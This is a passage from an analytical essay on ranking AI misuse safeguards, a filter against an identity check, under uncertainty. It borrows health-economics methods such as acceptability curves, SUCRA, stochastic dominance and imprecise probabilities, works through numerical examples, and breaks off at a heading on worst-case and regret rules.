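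The method depends on consistent use, and GiveWell found places where it had not applied it. It had used raw test results to estimate how much insecticide resistance weakens mosquito nets, which led it to reduce the nets' estimated effect by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. The tests are so noisy that results within one country often range from 0% to 100%. GiveWell thinks relying on the raw results may have steered money away from Chad. A developer who relied on one round of testing for each safeguard could misjudge the safeguards' relative strength in the same way.

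Critics had suggested that GiveWell instead rank programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of the estimated range. GiveWell declined because its inputs were already discounted, so the rule would penalise uncertain programmes twice. With raw estimates, the rule can also penalise uncertainty too little, because a fixed percentile isn't adjusted for how good safeguards usually are. In the example, the 20th percentiles are about 6.3 for the new safeguard and 5.6 for the tested one, so the new one would still rank higher.

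### New safeguards and wrong models

Shrinkage could also entrench familiar safeguards. A new safeguard starts with little evidence, so shrinkage sharply lowers its estimated value, nobody deploys it, and no one gathers the missing evidence. Berman and colleagues confirm part of this worry, finding that shrinking estimates towards the average can underrate an option that really is far better than the rest.

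However, the formula is less conservative than it looks, because the discount depends on the size of the error relative to the real variation in quality. If new safeguards vary twice as much in quality as established ones, with a prior standard deviation of 2, the estimate of 8 falls only to 6 and the new safeguard keeps its lead. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) allows some of this flexibility by using a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment. Shrinkage also raises poor estimates. A new safeguard at 1 unit per million would rise to 3.4 and overtake a well-tested one at 3, which would rise only to 3.2. Developers can also reduce the discount by testing. If a better test halved the error on the new safeguard and the estimate stayed at 8, the adjusted figure would be 6. The danger of entrenchment is greatest when developers apply the discount but don't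 pay for the test.

Shrinkage helps least when the model behind the estimates is wrong. Suppose an analyst ignores substitution and so counts every blocked attacker as harm prevented. Drawing more samples from the same model will not reveal the mistake. The analyst could allow for unknown mistakes by assuming a larger error, which moves the estimate closer to the prior. But if the prior is based on earlier studies that also ignored substitution, it will be too high as well. GiveWell concedes that its adjustments cannot deal with this kind of uncertainty, and that it can rarely check whether they bring an estimate closer to the truth.

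GiveWell treats cost-effectiveness as its most important consideration, but also weighs evidence from outside the model, including expert opinion and the track record of the people running a programme. Coverage Critic likewise favours options that look good under several models. This approach seems right for safeguards, but without a single formula, two careful developers could weigh the outside evidence differently and reach different rankings.

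## Ranking safeguards by their chance of being the best

A developer who reports only that the filter ranks first leaves out how close the ranking was. Health economists often also report the probability that each option has the highest net benefit. They calculate this probability for a range of values per unit of benefit, because readers will disagree about that value, and plot the results as a *cost-effectiveness acceptability curve*. The 68% that Claxton and colleagues gave for donepezil is one point on such a curve.

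Ben van Hout and three colleagues introduced the curve in 1994, when analysts were still struggling to put confidence intervals around cost-effectiveness ratios. *25 Years of the Cost Effectiveness Acceptability Curve* (2019), from the health economics research organisation OHE, credits the curve with making uncertainty readable for non-mathematicians. NICE's guidelines and the recommendations of an American expert panel now include it. The curve is attractive for comparing AI safeguards because a regulator who reads that the filter has a 60% chance of being best also learns that there is a 40% chance that something else is better, which a bare ranking would hide.

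### From simulation draws to a curve

An analyst who uses the method of Murray and colleagues already has most of what the curve requires. If each random draw also includes how well each safeguard works and what it costs, the analyst can calculate every safeguard's net benefit at a chosen value per unit and note which is highest. The filter's probability of being best at that value is the share of 10,000 draws in which it has the highest net benefit. The analyst then changes the value and repeats the count with the same draws. The comparison should also include having no safeguard, which has a net benefit of zero.

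*Using and interpreting cost-effectiveness acceptability curves*, by Fenwick, Marshall and colleagues, compares drugs that control the heart's rate with drugs that control its rhythm, using a trial of 4,060 patients with an irregular heartbeat. Patients on rate control lived 0.08 years longer on average, a difference that was not statistically significant, and cost $5,077 less. The researchers resampled the trial data 10,000 times, and rate control was cheaper every time. On the acceptability curve, it had a 99.94% chance of being the better choice if a year of life is valued at $50,000 and a 99.42% chance at $100,000, so a doctor could choose it with great confidence at either value. The curve falls slightly because rate control shortened lives in a few resamples, and those count for more as the value of a year rises.

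The safeguards in the worked example are much harder to separate. Suppose the developer gives a 60% probability to a skilled share (q) of 0.2 and 40% to 0.9, instead of even odds. The filter then removes 51.2 units on average, and the identity check still removes 60.

| Value per unit (v) | Chance of being best: neither / filter / identity check | Expected net benefit: filter | Expected net benefit: identity check | Highest expected net benefit |
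|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1M | 100% / 0% / 0% | −$4.9M | −$9.0M | Neither |
| $0.17M | 40% / 60% / 0% | −$1.3M | −$4.8M | Neither |
| $0.3M | 0% / 60% / 40% | $5.4M | $3.0M | Filter |
| $0.5M | 0% / 60% / 40% | $15.6M | $15.0M | Filter |
| $1M | 0% / 60% / 40% | $41.2M | $45.0M | Identity check |

### The likeliest winner can be the worse choice

The filter has a 60% chance of being best at every value above $0.25M, so a developer who ranked safeguards by that chance would choose it however highly they valued safety. But above about $0.57M, the identity check has the higher expected net benefit. At $1M per unit, the filter's net benefit is $13M higher than the identity check's if q is 0.2 and $29M lower if q is 0.9. The 40% chance of the larger shortfall outweighs the 60% chance of the smaller gain, but the curve shows only how often each safeguard is best, not by how much. Similarly, at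 $0.17M the filter will probably beat having no safeguard but loses $1.3M on average.

Kamiński and Jakubczyk, in *On the Properties of Stochastic Multiple-Criteria Comparison Methods in Health Technology Assessment*, point out that ranking by the chance of being best is the right rule for someone who cares only that later evidence confirms the choice, so that every wrong choice is equally bad. An official who expects blame for any mistake might feel that way. But it is a strange attitude to take on behalf of the people a catastrophe would harm, because they care a good deal about how wrong the choice was.

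Kamiński and Jakubczyk cite earlier work showing that, with two options, the two rules agree if the uncertainty about each option's net benefit is symmetric. Estimates of misuse risk are unlikely to be symmetric, because multiplying several uncertain factors usually gives many modest results and a few enormous ones. A safeguard that is worthwhile because of those few results can have the lower net benefit in most draws.

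With three or more options, the one with the highest expected net benefit may never be the most likely to be best, whatever the value per unit, even if the distributions are symmetric. Barton, Briggs and Fenwick (2008) found this in *Optimal cost-effectiveness decisions* by assuming normal distributions and varying how uncertain the options were and how closely their results moved together. An option can also be the most likely to be best when a mix of two others would achieve more for the same money. The paper concludes that analysts can use curves of each option's chance of being best to show uncertainty, but shouldn't use them to choose an option.

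They prefer to plot the *acceptability frontier*, which Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher had proposed in *Representing uncertainty* (2001). The analyst finds the option with the highest expected net benefit at each value per unit, then plots only that option's chance of being best. In the worked example, having no safeguard has the highest expected net benefit up to about $0.2M per unit. The filter has the highest from there to $0.57M, with a 60% chance of being best, and the identity check has the highest above that, with a 40% chance. A reader who values a unit at $1M would see that the identity check has the highest expected net benefit but probably won't turn out to be the best option, which the developer should be ready to explain.

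### Adding near copies

A safeguard's chance of being the best also depends on which others it is compared with. Kamiński and Jakubczyk give an example in which one therapy has an average net benefit of 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and another has an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The second is more likely to be the best, by 54% to 46%. When they add a third therapy with the same average and standard deviation as the second, the second and third each have a 28% chance of being the best, and the first has a 44% chance despite having the lowest average.

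The filter could lose its lead in the same way. Suppose two suppliers offer versions of it that cost the same and perform almost identically, each slightly ahead in half of the draws. When q is 0.2, each version has a 30% chance of being best, and the identity check leads with 40%, without any new evidence about it. This is the older kind of rank reversal, which Belton and Gear found in the analytic hierarchy process. Ranking by expected net benefit avoids it because an option's average doesn't depend on its competitors. Whoever draws up the list can manipulate a ranking by chance of being best, and a developer who tests ten variants of one filter could distort it by accident.

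An option's chance of being the best means little when the list is long. Wolff, Qendri and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty*, applied nine ways of showing uncertainty to three published models, one of which had 108 schedules for monitoring lung cancer patients. With that many similar schedules, hardly any has much chance of being best. In another of the models, with 37 breast cancer strategies, one strategy had the highest expected net benefit over a range of values but less than a 20% chance of being best. A low chance matters little when the options are nearly identical, because choosing the wrong one loses very little benefit. Wolff and colleagues tried counting every strategy within 0.05% of the best as the best, which makes the curves easier to read but adds an arbitrary cutoff.

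### Why untested safeguards do well

An option with very uncertain effects is more likely to rank either first or last. *Graphical Tools for Network Meta-Analysis in STATA*, a guide to comparing many treatments at once, warns that ranking by the chance of being best can favour treatments with little evidence behind them. Ranking safeguards this way would reward developers for not testing them.

Part of the problem goes away if the probabilities include a prior. Fenwick, O'Brien and Briggs (2004), in *Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves*, stress that the curve shows the probability that an option is cost-effective only in a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior. Without a prior, the curve is a relabelled significance test. For the two safeguards used earlier to illustrate shrinkage, simulating from the raw estimates gives the new safeguard an 83% chance of being better than the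 tested one. Including the prior lowers that chance to 21%. A published curve based on raw estimates is therefore still subject to the optimizer's curse, even though it appears to have dealt with uncertainty.

Using a prior doesn't remove the advantage that more uncertain options have, though. *Beyond the cost-effectiveness acceptability curve* (Epstein, 2019) simulated seven therapies for varicose veins, using stylised but fairly realistic inputs. Therapy F was *dominated*, meaning that another therapy was cheaper and more effective on average, so F could never have the highest expected net benefit. It still had a 33% chance of ranking first when a healthy year of life was valued at £20,000, and above £65,000 it was the therapy most likely to rank first. Epstein proposes reporting each therapy's chance of taking every rank. The table gives the results at £20,000 for F and the two therapies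 with the highest average net benefit.

| | Therapy D | Therapy C | Therapy F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position by average net benefit | 1st | 2nd | 4th |
| Chance of ranking first | 54% | 4% | 33% |
| Chance of a place in the top two | 86% | 25% | 58% |
| Chance of a place in the top three | 96% | 63% | 63% |
| Chance of a place in the top four | 99% | 86% | 72% |
| Summary rank score (SUCRA) | 89% | 63% | 66% |

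F came fifth or worse more than a quarter of the time, so it is a gamble. The first-place figures alone would make it look like a strong contender and make C look hopeless, even though C is dependable. D dominates the other therapies in the sense that it is at least as likely as any of them to reach each rank or better, so it is the best choice whatever the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

The bottom row summarises each option's ranks in one number, SUCRA ("surface under the cumulative ranking curve"). It is the average of an option's chances of being in the top one, the top two and so on, up to all places but the last. In practice, SUCRA does better than the chance of being best. Ades, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis*, re-examined ten analyses behind NICE guidelines. For each analysis, they worked out how many treatments a rule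 based on expected value would recommend, then took the same number from the top of each of the other rankings. Ranking by SUCRA gave the same treatments as the expected-value rule in all ten cases, while ranking by the chance of being best did so in six.

Epstein objects that SUCRA has no basis in anyone's preferences. It puts F above C only because it treats a fall from first to second as being as bad as a fall from sixth to seventh. Someone who dreads a poor result would prefer C. SUCRA also ignores the distance between ranks, so a second-place safeguard gets the same credit whether it trails the first by one unit of risk or by thirty.

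The score also doesn't show how good the evidence is. *Approaches to interpreting and choosing the best treatments in network meta-analyses* (Mbuagbaw, Rochwerg and colleagues, 2017) describes a comparison of six fluids for patients with sepsis. The top two scored 84% and 75%, but no trial had compared them directly, and the evidence for any difference between them was of very low certainty. The journal's reviewers insisted that the rankings be left out of the published comparison.

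Ades and colleagues propose a replacement for readers who want a ranking that penalises uncertainty. They take each option's expected value and subtract the average loss from choosing it when the standard option would have been better. With the earlier even odds for q and a value of $0.3M per unit, this would reduce the filter's expected value by $1.1M, from $4.1M to $3M, and leave the identity check's at $3M, so the two would tie. A risk-neutral developer has no reason to make this deduction, but unlike SUCRA and the chance of being best, it takes into account how much the developer stands to lose.

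### What a published ranking should show

Wolff and colleagues recommend showing each option's chance of being best with its *expected loss*, the average shortfall from whichever option turns out best. For the worked example, with a 60% probability that q is 0.2, both measures fit in one small table.

| Value per unit (v) | Filter: chance of being best | Filter: expected loss | Identity check: chance of being best | Identity check: expected loss |
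|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3M | 60% | $2.1M | 40% | $4.4M |
| $0.5M | 60% | $4.8M | 40% | $5.4M |
| $1M | 60% | $11.6M | 40% | $7.8M |

The option with the lowest expected loss always has the highest expected net benefit, so the table both ranks the safeguards and shows how fragile the ranking is. The filter's chance of being best is 60% in every row, but the expected loss from choosing it rises more than fivefold from the first row to the last. The lower of the two losses in each row is also the most that perfect information about q would be worth.

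Developers who publish such a table should treat near copies of a safeguard as one entry, or at least say how many variants they compared. Full rank probabilities are worth adding when a developer might install several safeguards or lose its first choice to a published jailbreak. Developers should also report the quality of the evidence beside the numbers, since a 60% chance of being the best could come from months of independent attacks or from a few hours of guesswork.

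As Wolff and colleagues note, this kind of simulation can't reveal a mistake in its model's structure, such as leaving out substitution. An analyst who doubts the structure could publish a separate table for each rival model instead of averaging their results.

Under deep uncertainty, people will dispute the developer's 60% as well, so it would help to publish the probability at which the choice changes. At $1M per unit, the identity check has the higher expected net benefit as long as the probability that q is 0.9 is above about 31%. A regulator who thinks 40% is too high can then see whether their own figure would change the decision.

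## Ranking only where one safeguard dominates another

A regulator who requires developers to replace one safeguard with another has to justify the decision to people who value safety differently and differ in how much risk they will accept. Some analysts would therefore rank one safeguard above another only when everyone with reasonable preferences would agree, and they then say that the first *dominates* the second. They leave all other pairs unranked because any ranking would impose some people's values on everyone else.

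### Three kinds of dominance

The strictest kind of dominance requires one option to do at least as well as the other in every scenario and better in at least one. The ranking doesn't depend on how likely the scenarios are, so developers who disagree completely about the skilled share, q, can still accept it. Suppose a supplier offers an improved filter for the same $10M, which stops 85% of the harm from novices and 30% of the harm from skilled attackers. It removes 74 units of risk if q is 0.2 and 35.5 if q is 0.9, compared with 68 and 26 for the original filter. It also removes more risk at every other value of q, so no one has a reason to keep the original.

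*First-order stochastic dominance* is easier to achieve but requires probabilities. One option dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of result and a higher chance of reaching some level. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gives the example of two tickets for a coin toss, one paying $1 for heads and the other $2 for tails. The tails ticket pays nothing if the coin lands heads, so it isn't better in every scenario. But both tickets offer a 50% chance of at least $1, and only the tails ticket offers any chance of $2. Tarsney argues that nobody could reason their way to choosing the heads ticket, since the tails ticket is at least as likely to match any result they hope for. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice that permits choosing a stochastically dominated option.

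*Second-order stochastic dominance* covers only risk-averse choosers, who never prefer a gamble to a certain amount equal to its average. One option dominates another at second order if no risk-averse chooser would prefer the other. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, set out a test for each order. If F(x) is the chance that an option's result is x or less, A dominates B when

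first order: F(x) for A ≤ F(x) for B, at every x

second order: area under F up to x for A ≤ area under F up to x for B, at every x

and the inequality is strict somewhere.

In the worked example, where q is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9, the identity check always removes 60 units, while the filter has a 50% chance of removing 68 and otherwise removes fewer than 60. Neither therefore dominates the other at first order. The table applies the tests to net benefit.

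| Value per unit (v) | Filter: net benefit if q is 0.2 / 0.9 | Identity check: net benefit | Dominant at first order | Dominant at second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1M | −$3.2M / −$7.4M | −$9M | Filter | Filter |
| $0.3M | $10.4M / −$2.2M | $3M | Neither | Neither |
| $0.5M | $24M / $3M | $15M | Neither | Identity check |
| $1M | $58M / $16M | $45M | Neither | Identity check |

At $0.5M per unit, only the filter can produce a result between $3M and $15M, and it has a 50% chance of producing $3M. This gives the identity check a lead of 12 × 0.5 = 6 in the area test. Between $15M and $24M, that lead shrinks by 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, to 1.5. It never falls below zero, so the identity check dominates at second order. At $0.3M per unit, the two areas are 2.6 and 3.7, so the identity check no longer dominates.

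The better choice switches from the filter to the identity check at $0.385M per unit, the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio between the two safeguards. Above that value, risk-averse developers agree with risk-neutral ones that the identity check is better. They must also agree on the probabilities of the two scenarios, because the switching point depends on them. At $0.1M per unit, the filter is better than the identity check in both scenarios, but having no safeguard is better than either.

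### Why the test belongs on remaining harm plus cost

The worked example fixes the pathway's total harm at 100 units, so a safeguard that removes more harm always leaves less. This is not always true when the total is uncertain. Suppose the total is equally likely to be 50 or 150 units, and two safeguards cost the same.

| | Removed if total is 50 | Removed if total is 150 | Left if total is 50 | Left if total is 150 |
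|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 42 | 22 | 8 | 128 |
| Safeguard B | 20 | 40 | 30 | 110 |

A dominates B at first order in units removed, because A's larger removal is 42 units to B's 40 and its smaller removal is 22 to B's 20. Yet a cautious regulator could sensibly prefer B, because B removes 40 units when harm is greatest and A removes only 22. A filter could easily resemble A if the severe case is the one with many skilled attackers, who get past filters more often.

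The tests miss this because they use each distribution separately. *A new stochastic dominance criterion for dependent random variables with applications* (2026) calls this the main drawback of ordinary stochastic dominance when the quantities depend on each other, as the returns on two assets do. An analyst comparing safeguards can add each one's remaining harm to its cost in each scenario, then compare the totals.

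When we include the cost, however, a safeguard can make the worst outcome worse than it would be without protection. *The Family of Alpha,[a,b] Stochastic Orders* (2019) considers someone who can pay to make a loss less likely. If the loss happens anyway, that person has also lost the payment.

Suppose the pathway in the worked example is a 1% yearly chance of a single catastrophe costing $5B, so the expected harm is $50M a year, or $0.5M per unit. Averaged over the two values of q, the filter cuts the chance to 0.53% and the identity check cuts it to 0.40%. In a year with a catastrophe, the total bill is $5,000M with no safeguard, $5,010M with the filter and $5,015M with the identity check, so someone who cared only about the worst possible year would buy nothing. Neither safeguard dominates having none, even at second order, and the identity check no longer dominates the filter. The earlier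 table shows that people averse to uncertainty about *expected* harm would prefer the identity check, but not everyone averse to uncertainty about the harm that actually occurs would.

Economists have long known that greater caution does not always justify more spending on prevention. *Optimal prevention with possibilistic and mixed background risk* (2017) cites a finding by Dionne and Eeckhoudt that greater risk aversion can raise or lower the amount people should spend to make a loss less likely.

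### Almost dominance

Accepting a higher chance of a $5B catastrophe to save $10M in the year the catastrophe happens seems unreasonable. Leshno and Levy wanted to exclude such preferences. In one of their examples, people choose between $1 for certain and a gamble with a 99% chance of $1M and a 1% chance of nothing. The gamble does not dominate the certain $1, because someone might care only about the first dollar.

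Leshno and Levy's remedy is to calculate the share of the area between the two distribution curves where the favoured option is behind. For the $1M gamble, that share is about one part in a hundred million. An option *almost dominates* at first order if the share is at most ε, a limit the analyst sets below 0.5. Everyone whose value for an extra dollar varies by no more than a factor of 1/ε − 1 across the possible results then agrees on the ranking. The rule approaches strict dominance as ε approaches zero, and ranking by expected value as ε approaches 0.5.

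The worked example is far from strict dominance. At $0.5M per unit, the identity check is behind in 43% of the area, so only people for whom the value of an extra dollar varies by a factor of 1.33 or less are guaranteed to agree. Even at a huge value per unit, that share stays above 19%. In Leshno and Levy's stylised comparison of stocks with bonds, stocks are behind in 9.5% of the area after one period and 0.5% after ten.

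Almost dominance at second order works better for the $5B catastrophe. There the identity check fails the strict test against the filter only because it adds $5M to the bill in the worst year, a violation of about 0.2% of the area by Leshno and Levy's measure. But *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Tzeng, Huang and Shih, 2013) gives a counterexample to the theorem behind their second-order definition and proposes a new definition. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* proposes another, which leaves out extremely risk-averse decision makers.

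Someone still has to choose ε. Leshno and Levy suggest an experiment in which researchers raise the best outcome of one gamble until, say, 95% of subjects pick it. But a limit that suits gambles over money may not suit catastrophes. A small area of violation can contain a small chance of a terrible result, so an analyst who tolerates small first-order violations may ignore the outcomes that matter most. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) uses second-order tests to compare models on measures such as toxicity, on the grounds that first-order tests assess the worst outputs poorly.

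Developers who relax the dominance test can also lose its guarantee. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, trained a language model to lower the whole distribution of harmfulness scores for its answers, not just the average. Because first-order dominance leaves many pairs of distributions unranked, they required a minimum total improvement over a reference model, summed across the distribution. Their model gave less harmful answers than one trained to limit the average score, and was about as helpful. But a model could meet this minimum by improving greatly on ordinary answers while getting worse on the most harmful ones.

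### When other uncertainty creates dominance

A developer choosing a safeguard is also uncertain about its own revenue, lawsuits and much else. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, proved that such background uncertainty can make one option dominate another when neither did before. If one option has a higher average, some independent background risk will make it dominate at first order when added to both. If the averages are equal, adding a background risk to both can make the option with the lower variance dominate at second order.

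Tarsney, who found the same effect independently, explains it with a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or lose one. The total number of lives saved also includes a background number that doesn't depend on the gamble. For any target total, the gamble can raise the total to the target if the background is up to two lives short, and can lower it below the target if the background has less than one life to spare. When the background is so uncertain that all these numbers are about equally likely, the gamble is roughly twice as likely to help as to hurt. This is true for every target, so taking the gamble dominates refusing it.

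The background uncertainty does not have to be very large if the stakes are small. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, consider a bet with an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10. Accepting the bet dominates declining it for anyone whose wealth varies independently of the bet and follows a logistic distribution (similar to a bell curve, but with thicker tails) with a standard deviation of at least $200.

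In the worked example, at $0.3M per unit, switching from the identity check to the filter brings an even chance of gaining $7.4M or losing $5.2M. Mu and colleagues' formula implies that the filter dominates for a developer whose other results vary with a standard deviation of about $32M a year. A cautious board that preferred the identity check's certain $3M would be choosing a dominated option. It could avoid that conclusion only by judging the safeguard separately from the rest of the company's finances, which economists call *narrow framing*.

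That is a strong argument against caution if its conditions hold, but it is doubtful that they hold for safeguards. The background uncertainty has to be large compared with what is at stake, and $32M is enough only if the developer counts the harm at its expected value. If the pathway is instead a 1% chance of a $3B catastrophe, which has the same expected harm at this value per unit, the background needs a standard deviation of about $9B, assuming exponential tails. A government that counts all harm to its citizens may well face that much uncertainty, but many companies would not. A catastrophe ten times as large and a tenth as likely would require a standard deviation about ten times as large.

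Tarsney's figures follow the same pattern. Suppose the background is 95% likely to fall within 500 lives either way, and an option has a 50% chance of causing one death. To dominate doing nothing, the option needs a 25.2% chance of saving two lives, barely more than the 25% at which it breaks even in expected value. If it might save 2,000 lives instead, it needs a chance of about 0.3%, twelve times the break-even chance.

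The background must also have thick tails. Pomatto and colleagues show that neither a normal distribution nor one with upper and lower limits is enough in general. Harm from catastrophes may well have thick tails. Mu and colleagues make an exception for people whose losses are capped, for whom a wide enough normal distribution will do. Bankruptcy caps a company's losses, but the victims of a catastrophe bear the losses beyond that cap, so a regulator shouldn't accept the exception as a reason to take the gamble.

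Independence is probably the hardest condition to meet. A war could bring in more skilled attackers while causing many other harms, so the filter would work worst in years that were already bad. Navarro and Zapata (2025), in *Stochastic dominance of sums of risks under dependence conditions*, note that a risk and the noise around it usually rise and fall together because they share an environment. *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities* (2026) stresses that the correlation between two risks affects whether someone averse to one remains averse to it when the other is present. If the filter tends to fail in bad years, the board again has a good reason to prefer the identity check.

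Even where all the conditions hold, these results depend on the assumed probabilities. Someone who ranks by expected value can use them to answer a more cautious critic, but not a critic who rejects the even odds on q.

### What dominance leaves unranked

The main objection to ranking only by dominance is that it leaves most real pairs unranked. In the worked example, even the second-order test gives no order for values between about $0.15M and $0.385M per unit. Adding scenarios makes it less likely that one safeguard leads in all of them. If two safeguards are equally likely to lead in each scenario, and the scenarios are independent, the chance that the same one leads in all ten is 1 in 512. A supplier who dislikes a ranking can also block it by finding one odd scenario in which its own product does better. The developer still has to install something, and without a ranking it will probably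 keep whatever it already has, a bias that Claxton and colleagues criticised in significance tests.

Defenders reply that dominance can still shorten the list. Epstein's dominance test on the varicose vein therapies put D first, with C, A and G behind it in that order. The volatile therapy F could come second, third or fourth, depending on the decision-maker's attitude to risk, and the order of B, G and E also remained open. A health service that wanted only one therapy could still discard everything except D.

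One safeguard is most likely to dominate another when both are versions of the same system. If Anthropic's newer, cheaper classifier system also stops at least as much harm from every kind of attacker as the original, it dominates the original, and Anthropic can retire the original without estimating q or v. A developer with thirty versions of a filter might be able to discard most of them this way before the harder comparison with identity checks.

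Discarding a dominated safeguard is safe only if the developer will install just one and trusts the estimates. A filter that is worse than another on its own may still be worth adding if it catches attacks the other misses. And if the estimates are rough, one safeguard may appear better in every scenario only because all the scenarios share the same error, such as an overestimate of how many novices that safeguard stops.

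## Sets of probabilities, regret and safeguards that cannot be ranked

Expected value, the chance of being best and stochastic dominance all require a probability for each possible value of the skilled share, q. The worked example used even odds and then a 60% chance of the lower value, and no evidence favours either assignment. Claxton and colleagues would tell a developer to pick a figure and let others dispute it. Supporters of *imprecise probability* reply that evidence this thin supports only a range of probabilities. If the filter is better at one end of the range and the identity check at the other, they conclude that the two safeguards cannot be ranked.

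### The case for a range

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. The first is fair, and about half of a hundred tosses have come up heads. The second may be biased either way, and nobody has seen it tossed. Someone who must give a single probability of heads will probably say 50% for both, which hides the difference in evidence. If ranges are allowed, they can say exactly 50% for the first coin and anything from 0% to 100% for the second. Developers' knowledge of q is closer to the second case.

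People who prefer a single probability can record the difference by noting how easily that probability would change, which a commenter on the forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* would try first. One more toss would barely move the estimate for the first coin but could move the second a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this captures the difference, but says it can't justify preferring to bet on the fair coin, a preference that seems reasonable.

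Ranges also suit groups whose members disagree, because each member's probability can stay in the set. Averaging the probabilities can lose a judgment that the members share. Suppose two experts both think the filter and the identity check fail independently of each other. One gives each safeguard a 1/3 chance of failing, and the other gives each a 2/3 chance. On average, each safeguard has a 1/2 chance of failing, so if the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 25%. But the experts' own probabilities of both failing are 1/9 and 4/9, which average about 28%. The averaged probabilities therefore imply that the failures are correlated, although neither expert believes that.

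### A pair with no ranking

At a value of $0.4M per unit, the filter has a net benefit of $17.2M if q is 0.2 and $0.4M if q is 0.9. The identity check has a net benefit of $9M in both cases. Suppose the evidence allows any probability from 0.3 to 0.7 that q is 0.9. Like the other numbers, this range is illustrative.

| Probability that q is 0.9 | Filter: expected net benefit | Identity check: expected net benefit |
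|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $12.2M | $9M |
| 0.488 | $9.0M | $9M |
| 0.7 | $5.4M | $9M |

The filter ranks first if the probability is below 0.488, and the identity check does if it is higher. The evidence is consistent with probabilities on both sides of 0.488, so the developer has no grounds for ranking either safeguard above the other.

Unranked safeguards are not tied. If the developer thought the two safeguards equally good, any discount on one would make it the better choice. But if the supplier cuts the price of the filter by $1M, the break-even probability rises to 0.548, which is still inside the range, so the safeguards remain unranked. The filter would need a discount of about $3.6M to be better throughout the range, and the identity check would need one of about $3.2M. Philosophers call two options *incomparable* when neither is better, they are not equally good, and a small improvement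 to one doesn't make it better than the other.

A behaviourist would object that the developer has to install some safeguard, and that it prefers whichever one it installs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that incomparability shows up in behaviour, because a small discount on one of two equally good options settles the choice between them, but need not do so when the options are incomparable.

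### Three rules for shortening the list

A developer who cannot rank every option can still discard some. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules, three of which often leave more than one option. *Interval dominance* discards an option if its highest expected value within the range is below another option's lowest. *Maximality*, which the statistician Peter Walley favoured, discards an option if a single alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. *E-admissibility*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi defended, is the strictest of the three. It keeps an option only if, for at least one probability in the range, no other option has a higher expected value.

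Troffaes illustrates the rules with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%.

| Bet | Payoff on heads / tails | Range of expected value | Which rules keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 / 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | All three |
| 2 | 0 / 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | All three |
| 3 | 3 / 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | All three |
| 4 | 0.5 / 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 / 2.35 | 2.35 | Interval dominance and maximality |
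| 6 | 4.1 / −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance only |

Bets 1 and 6 have overlapping ranges, but bet 1 is better at every probability consistent with the evidence. Interval dominance does not rank them because it compares one bet's best case with the other's worst, even though the same coin decides both bets. Two safeguards with overlapping published ranges may also have a clear ranking if their results depend on the same q.

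No single rival beats bet 5 throughout the range, but at every probability at least one rival beats it. Choosing bet 2 a fifth of the time and bet 3 otherwise would yield 2.40 on average whichever way the coin landed, more than bet 5's 2.35. Troffaes therefore suggests that bet 5 should perhaps not count as optimal, which favours E-admissibility over maximality.

With only two options, those two rules always give the same result. In the worked example, all three rules keep both safeguards and discard the option of no safeguard, because the filter's expected net benefit is at least $5.4M throughout the range.

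### How far experts disagree

A realistic range would have to reflect how much informed people disagree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and can revise their own. Participants judged the severity only of risks they knew about. One category covered cyberattacks and weapons, from national weapons programmes to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. On average, participants gave it a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100B in losses. The average was 12% if governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk.

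The study's interval of 15.1% to 27.5% around the 21% is a confidence interval for the average, so individual answers can fall well outside it. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They also disagreed about priorities. Each expert could choose three top concerns from 24 risks, and the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

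Some of the disagreement may come from how people read the question. One participant wrote that the economic damage from cyberattacks already exceeds the threshold for a catastrophe each year. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these figures aren't directly comparable because one tournament counted only events that kill at least 800 million people.

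The study did not cover how skilled attackers are or which mitigations work, so the developer can't use it to check whether 0.3 to 0.7 is the right range. It is more relevant to the value per unit, v, because someone who thinks the pathway is half as dangerous should value a unit half as much. At $0.2M per unit instead of $0.4M, the identity check loses $3M whatever q is. The filter's expected net benefit falls from a gain of $1.1M to a loss of $2.3M as the probability that q is 0.9 rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The developer's choice is then between the filter and no safeguard. Experts whose estimates of the total danger differ by a factor of two, which seems modest by the standards of this study, would therefore disagree about which options to consider.

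### Choosing by the worst case or by regret

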